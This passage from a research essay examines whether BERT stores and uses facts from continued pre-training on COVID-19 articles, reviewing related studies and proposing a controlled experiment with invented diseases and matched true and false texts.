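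After training on 100 facts, the larger Flan-T5 answered 43% of the combined questions about them, but this fell to 28% with 1,000 facts and 20% with 3,500. These scores may overstate its ability to make the connection, because a model can sometimes answer without it. For example, the question about "Gold Digger" still mentions a chorus from a woman's perspective, which may be enough to identify the song without recognizing West.

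Many claims about COVID-19 require a connection of this kind. An article might state that the virus spreads through respiratory droplets, while the claim to be checked is that masks reduce infections. BERT could store the sentence about droplets and still be no better at judging the claim about masks.

### Training designed to teach facts

Generating more varied text about the same facts can improve on ordinary continued pre-training. *PASTA* (2026) combines paraphrasing with self-training, in which a model learns from its own output, to teach large models detailed facts of the kind found in news articles. Accuracy on questions about unknown facts rose from 0.02 to as much as 0.82. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also generates synthetic text. It calls standard continued pre-training on small collections of text ineffective, citing evidence that a model may need thousands of examples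 of each fact.

The amount of continued pre-training on text still varies widely. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), the medical model MedGemma had none, while the scientific model Intern-S1 had 5 trillion tokens. All these models generate text and most are far larger than BERT, so the gains may not carry over to it. Recall may also be the wrong measure for tasks such as judging a claim, which is closer to recognizing a correct fact than to recalling one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models learn these two abilities at different points in training.

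Other methods add information about entities directly. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *KEPLER*, continued RoBERTa-base's masked-word training but added a second exercise with facts from Wikidata. The model turns the Wikipedia description of each entity into a vector. For a fact such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), training then adjusts the vectors so that

$$\text{Dante} + \text{born-in} \approx \text{Florence}$$

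KEPLER can make a vector for any new entity that has a description, whereas older methods need a stored vector for each entity. To test this, Wang and colleagues set aside 7,475 entities that appear in none of the training facts. They report that KEPLER predicted missing facts about these entities very well, and that it improved results on various language tasks. Training on the Wikidata exercise alone gave poor results on language tasks, so the masked-word training was still necessary.

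KEPLER's success with new entities is weak evidence that it stores facts about them, because it receives their descriptions during the test. RoBERTa's original training text may also have covered many of these entities, since they were missing only from the Wikidata facts.

*KALA* (Kang, Baek and Hwang, 2022) leaves out continued pre-training. During fine-tuning, the system learns a vector for each entity in the labelled examples and uses it to adjust the model's own vectors wherever the entity's name appears. For a new entity, it uses the vectors of related entities, which it finds in a database of relations. For "restenosis", the renewed narrowing of a blood vessel, it can use the vectors for "asthma" and "pethidine". Kang and colleagues report better results than domain-adaptive pre-training in question answering and in finding names. On a set of questions about news, domain-adaptive pre-training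 used about 112 times as much data as KALA. But KALA can relate a new entity to others only if someone has already added it to the database, and the paper calls an entity "unseen" if it was missing only from the fine-tuning examples.

### Repeating falsehoods

Continued pre-training is not robust against misinformation in general, although Gevers and Daelemans described it as robust for BERT. For *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 well-known facts, each with one false alternative. One false alternative was that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. The statements came in many styles, including news reports, forum posts and academic prose.

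When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly stable, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the false one. The switch often came suddenly after a long period without change. When all the statements were false, the answers began to shift visibly after about 1,000 updates of four texts each, or roughly 77 statements per fact.

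At first, models trained on false answers could explain them fluently, for example by asserting that helium has four protons. With more training, the explanations became repetitive or incoherent. The models also did much worse on a test of common sense, so some of the damage was general.

These models had known the facts before training, so the false statements had to override that knowledge. BERT had no prior knowledge of COVID-19, so it might absorb falsehoods more easily, but it received far fewer of them. Gevers and Daelemans do not give their batch size, so the comparison of exposure below assumes eight texts per update. Some of the figures are calculated from the published settings.

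| Experiment | Exposures per fact | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 200 texts | Usually 1 | 25 |
| COVID-19, 10,000 texts | Usually 1 | 1,250 |
| Onoe and colleagues | 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 or 10 | 1,000 during the insertions |
| Zucchet and colleagues | About 32 | 16,000 |
| *Layer of Truth* | About 900 | 12,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | About 96,000 |

A single exposure teaches BERT less than it teaches a causal model, because a causal model has to predict every token, while BERT has to predict only the 15% picked in training. If an article mentions once that COVID-19 causes loss of smell, there is an 85% chance that BERT doesn't have to predict "smell". Over ten such mentions, there is about an 80% chance that it has to predict the word at least once. BERT could also learn the link in the other direction, when part of "COVID-19" is hidden and "smell"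 is visible, but the other pieces of the name are usually enough to predict the hidden part.

Forgetting would weaken the effect further. If BERT forgot as quickly as OLMo did with batches of 128, it would lose about 70% of the gain from the first text by the end of the 1,250 updates, before fine-tuning began. This estimate is rough because OLMo is a much larger causal model.

A low dose is a good explanation for why BERT might not have learned findings from single papers, but a weaker one for basic facts that many of the texts repeat. The falsehoods about these facts may have been too inconsistent. In the hockey example, the false answer was always "ball", but GPT-4 rewrote each COVID-19 text separately, so one text might say that the virus spreads through water, another that it spreads through insects, and a third only that it doesn't spread through droplets. Repetition would then do little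 to reinforce any one false claim.

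## What a sound test must rule out

If BERT judges claims about COVID-19 better after training on articles about the disease, it is tempting to conclude that it learned facts from the articles and uses them. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. BERT's original training text contained nothing about COVID-19.
2. The new articles contain the facts needed to judge the claims.
3. Continued pre-training stored those facts in BERT's weights.
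4. The fine-tuned classifier can draw on them.
5. If it does, training on false versions of the articles would change its score.

A test can give a false positive, suggesting that BERT uses new facts when it doesn't. It can also give a false negative, either by missing BERT's use of those facts or by suggesting that BERT can't use them when it only lacked suitable training. Comparing BERT with and without extra training tends to produce false positives. Measuring the content effect avoids most of these but tends to produce false negatives, because BERT can score the same after training on true and false text if any of the five premises fails.

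### The premises in the COVID-19 experiment

COVID-19 was only partly new to BERT, which already had some knowledge of coronaviruses and masks. That knowledge could help it after training on either kind of text, which would shrink the content effect. In a study with no plain BERT for comparison, the older knowledge could be mistaken for knowledge gained from continued pre-training, producing a false positive.

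It is more doubtful that the articles contained the facts BERT needed. Check-COVID takes its evidence from CORD-19, but the training texts came from LitCovid, a different collection of papers. Gevers and Daelemans had at least a million LitCovid texts and used 10,000 of them for the comparison with false text. If they picked those at random, a finding that appeared in only one text had at most a 1% chance of being included.

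Many of the claims also depend on details of time or number. Of the 450 claims that Wang and colleagues reserved for development and testing, 147 require reasoning about time and 93 about numbers. Judging one of them requires working out that testing twice a week is more frequent than testing once every two weeks. Their system searched for evidence and could label a claim as having too little. It scored a macro F1 of 63.34 on the claims written by students, but only 29.80 on those about time and 33.87 on those about numbers.

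If the articles lacked the relevant facts, equal scores after training on true and false text could be a false negative, because BERT might have used those facts if the articles had included them. Researchers could search the training texts for evidence about each claim and calculate the content effect only for claims with such evidence.

We also can't tell from the equal scores whether BERT stored any facts in its single training pass. If it stored none, the result holds for this training but may not hold for longer training. If it stored facts that the classifier couldn't use, it would be wrong to conclude from the equal scores that the facts never entered the weights.

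### Could BERT learn to reverse its answers?

The last premise, that false text would change the score, may be wrong. The following objection is based on how classifiers learn, not on an experiment. Gevers and Daelemans do not discuss it, and neither do the other studies described so far.

Suppose the false text reversed every fact and BERT stored all these falsehoods, such as that COVID-19 doesn't spread through droplets. Fine-tuning then trains BERT on about 800 real claims with correct labels, so claims that agree with what it stored are labelled "refuted" and those that contradict it are labelled "supported". The classifier can learn this rule as easily as the opposite one, because it only has to change the sign of some weights. BERT would then score as well as it would after training on true text, even though it used the falsehoods for every answer.

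More generally, let $q$ be the share of relevant facts that the text states correctly. A classifier that follows the text is right about a share $q$ of the claims, and one that reverses it is right about $1-q$. If BERT recalls everything but can't tell which facts are false, the best accuracy that fine-tuning can reach is

$$A = \max(q,\ 1-q)$$

This is 100% when the text is entirely true or entirely false, and 50% when half of it is false. So a wholly false text could be much less harmful than a half-false one, which makes the wholly false text a poor test of whether BERT uses what it stored.

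The main reply is that GPT-4 did not reverse the facts uniformly. Its instructions were to use antonyms, changed contexts and invented contrary facts, among other techniques. In one example from the prompt, the original text reports the discovery of a protein that affects how severe COVID-19 becomes, and the rewrite denies that the protein exists. A classifier can't recover every original fact from such rewrites by switching "true" and "false". Suppose that GPT-4 reversed 70% of the relevant facts, left 10% true and turned 20% into statements unrelated to the claims. A classifier that reversed its answers would get the 70% right, plus about half of the last 20% by guessing, for a total of about 80%, compared with 100% after training on true text.

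Complete reversal is also less useful because BERT had already learned mostly correct information about viruses and masks from Wikipedia. A classifier that reversed everything would get claims based on that knowledge wrong. The two effects are therefore unlikely to cancel exactly, but partial reversal could still hide a modest content effect, especially in an experiment this noisy.

### How well can a model do from the claim alone?

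Before attributing a score to stored facts, one has to know how much of it the wording alone could explain. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, measured this on FEVER, a large set of claims that a system is meant to check against Wikipedia. They fine-tuned BERT on the claims without the evidence. It chose the correct label out of three for 61.7% of the claims, while always giving the same label would score 33.3%. A leading system that received the evidence scored only about eight percentage points higher than BERT.

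Much of this came from how people had written the false claims. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. But BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, so it may have known some of the answers. To estimate how much such knowledge matters, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of model on the claims alone. It scored 57.3% when its word vectors came from earlier training on other text. When they started out random, so that the model had no prior knowledge, it scored 54.1%, still about 21 points above the baseline.

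Gevers and Daelemans' version of Check-COVID had only two labels, so a two-label score is a closer comparison. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, removed the FEVER claims with too little evidence and found that RoBERTa got 79.1% of the rest right from the claim alone and 92.2% when also given evidence. A claim-only score well above 50% is therefore weak evidence of stored facts.

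Plain BERT's score on Check-COVID comes from both hints in the claims' wording and older knowledge. Training a model with random weights on the same claims would show roughly how much the wording contributes. Wang and colleagues do not report a claim-only score.

Schuster and colleagues removed the hints by writing new claims and evidence, so that each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. BERT then had to use the evidence, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary two-label FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones. This method wouldn't test stored facts, though, because the right label depends entirely on the evidence in the input. To test stored facts, the same sentence should be true of some entities and false of others, so that the wording doesn't reveal the label but knowledge of the entity does.

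### Other controls

Before fine-tuning changes the weights, a cloze probe can test whether continued pre-training left a trace. *Layer of Truth* measures a model's preference between two answers as

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If BERT gives "droplets" a probability of 0.02 and "insects" 0.01, $\Delta$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A higher $\Delta$ after true text than after matched false text is evidence of storage. The measure uses no labels, so BERT cannot learn to reverse its answers.

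Text in the same style but on another topic isolates the effect of familiarity with the style. Gevers and Daelemans' fact-checking text about other subjects differs from research papers in both style and topic. Papers about asthma would be a better match, particularly if GPT-4 paraphrased them with the same prompt.

Freezing BERT's weights and training only a new classifier prevents the training from overwriting the new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li did something similar. They gave a trained model only a person's name and trained a simple classifier to predict the person's details from the resulting vectors. They kept the model fixed apart from a small adjustment to the word vectors. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked how well the model answered questions after fine-tuning, including for their BERT-like model. If a classifier on frozen weights used the new facts and an ordinarily fine-tuned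 BERT did not, fine-tuning probably caused the failure. A failure with frozen weights is harder to interpret, because the facts might be in lower layers that the classifier has no access to.

The entities in the test should also be absent from the fine-tuning examples. Every labelled claim in the COVID-19 experiment was about the same disease, so BERT could learn facts about it during fine-tuning. The label on a claim that masks reduce infections, for example, could help it judge another claim about masks. All the models were fine-tuned on these labels, whatever text they had been trained on before, so this would tend to reduce the content effect.

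Fine-tuning on claims about other entities would prevent this and make reversal much less likely. The classifier would train on diseases that BERT had correct facts about, and learn to label claims as true when they agree with what BERT has stored. If BERT had stored falsehoods about COVID-19 and used them, its accuracy on COVID-19 claims could then fall below 50%.

Finally, human participants can check whether the facts are needed. Arodi and colleagues gave six participants a sample of their passages, some without the sentences about people's jobs, and confirmed that this information was necessary. For COVID-19, the participants would have to be people who had never heard of the disease, which is another reason to prefer invented entities.

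### CREAK as an alternative task

*CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains about 13,000 true and false claims about 2,700 entities. One is "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick." Judging it requires the fact that Harry Potter is good at flying on a broomstick and the common sense that people can usually teach what they are good at. In a sample of 100 claims, the researchers found that 54 required both a fact and common sense, 28 mainly common sense and 18 mainly a fact.

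CREAK includes several of the controls described above. The standard models receive only the claim. The test claims are about different entities from the training claims and have different authors. CREAK also has 100 pairs of claims in which a small change of wording makes a true claim false. The table gives accuracy for models trained on CREAK.

| Model | Test claims | Near-identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
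| Always the same label | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Simple model based on word counts | 60.3% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.6% | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, entity names removed | 67.3% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa-large with Wikipedia passages | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| T5 with 3 billion weights | 85.1% | 70.0% |

Without the names, RoBERTa-large kept about 55% of its advantage over always giving the same label, and on the near-identical pairs it scored close to chance. Much of the ordinary test score therefore comes from wording and common sense, and the pairs are a stricter test. But the pairs contain only 200 claims, so the standard error is about 3.5 points and RoBERTa-base's 56.0% could be luck. A model the size of BERT-base might also score too low on them to show any effect of new facts.

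The bigger problem is that CREAK's entities are popular ones, such as George Orwell and giraffes, which probably appeared in BERT's original training data, so CREAK can't show whether continued pre-training adds facts about something new. Its training claims could still be used to fine-tune BERT before testing it on new entities, since they would teach the task without giving away anything about those entities. Its style of claim is also worth copying, because judging such claims takes more than recognizing a familiar sentence.

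### A stronger experiment

A test using invented diseases could include most of these controls at once. The closest existing example is Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented people, but it lacks a second version of the text that states different facts. *Layer of Truth* is a precedent for mixing true and false statements instead of making them all false.

A tester could invent 200 diseases named after surnames, such as "Hundley disease", and check that none of them exists. Ordinary surnames are better than nonsense words, which BERT handles badly. Each disease has six attributes, each with two possible values. For example, it spreads through water or air, and it mainly affects children or adults. A coin toss decides each value, so the name can't help BERT guess.

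Text A states all 1,200 facts in varied wordings. Text B is the same except that it switches 600 of them, with each attribute switched for half of the diseases. In text B, for example, Hundley disease might spread through air instead of water but still mainly affect children. There should be as many changes from "water" to "air" as from "air" to "water", so that both texts use the same words equally often. The experimenter then trains two identical copies of BERT, model A on text A and model B on text B.

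Both models are then fine-tuned on the same 600 labelled claims, one true and one false for each of 300 facts. These facts cover 100 of the diseases, and the texts agree on all of them. Because the labels match both texts, they don't train either model to reverse its answers. The test covers the other 100 diseases, with two claims for each of 600 facts. The texts agree on 300 of these facts and differ on the other 300. A claim counts as true if it agrees with Text A.

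The 75% and 25% in the table are only an example of what the scores might be if the models used the facts.

| What the models learned | Preference in blanks before fine-tuning | Agreed facts, both models | Switched facts, model A | Switched facts, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only style | Same for both models | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Facts they don't use | Each favours its own text | 50% | 50% | 50% |
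| Facts they use | Each favours its own text | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Familiarity with the style might raise both models' scores on ordinary medical claims, but it can't help here, because the same sentence is true of about half the diseases and false of the rest. If the models use the facts and get a share $s$ of the claims about agreed facts right, model B should get only $1-s$ of the claims about switched facts right. The content effect on the switched facts, measured in accuracy, is then

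$$s - (1-s) = 2s - 1$$

At 75% accuracy, the difference between the two models is 50 points. With 300 switched facts, its standard error is about four points if the two claims about each fact count as one observation. An effect of eight points would therefore be noticeable, and $s$ needs to be only 54% to produce it. Results also vary between training runs, so the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure several times with new coin tosses and random seeds.

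Separate models should be trained on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 statements of each fact. Even 1,000 would require only 1.2 million short statements, or about 24 million words at 20 words each, which is less than 1% of BERT's original training text. At the lower levels, ordinary medical text should make up the difference so that every model gets the same amount of training. If the preference in the blanks appeared at 10 repetitions but the effect on claims only at 1,000, BERT would need much more training to use a fact than to store a trace of it. If neither appeared even at 1,000, this kind of training probably doesn't store such facts.

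If the models stored the facts but didn't use them, repeating the fine-tuning with frozen weights could help show why. Another variation would reword most of the false claims in the fine-tuning examples to include "not" while keeping them false, and leave the test claims balanced. A drop in the content effect would suggest that BERT stops relying on facts when the wording is an easier cue, which may have happened with Check-COVID.

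A third text that switches all 1,200 facts would test the reversal objection directly. The fine-tuning labels would still follow Text A, so they would contradict everything the third model had learned about the diseases. If the third model still scored as well as model A, and models A and B were shown to use the facts, then equal scores after training on true and wholly false text would be no evidence that BERT had failed to use what it was trained on.

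Success on these claims might still mean only that BERT recognizes which words appeared together, such as "Hundley" and "water". Some test claims should therefore require a further inference, as those in CREAK do. For example, "Boiling drinking water helps to prevent Hundley disease" is plausible if the disease spreads through water but not if it spreads through air. The training text would never mention boiling water alongside any of the diseases, so BERT would have to combine the new fact with knowledge from its original pre-training.
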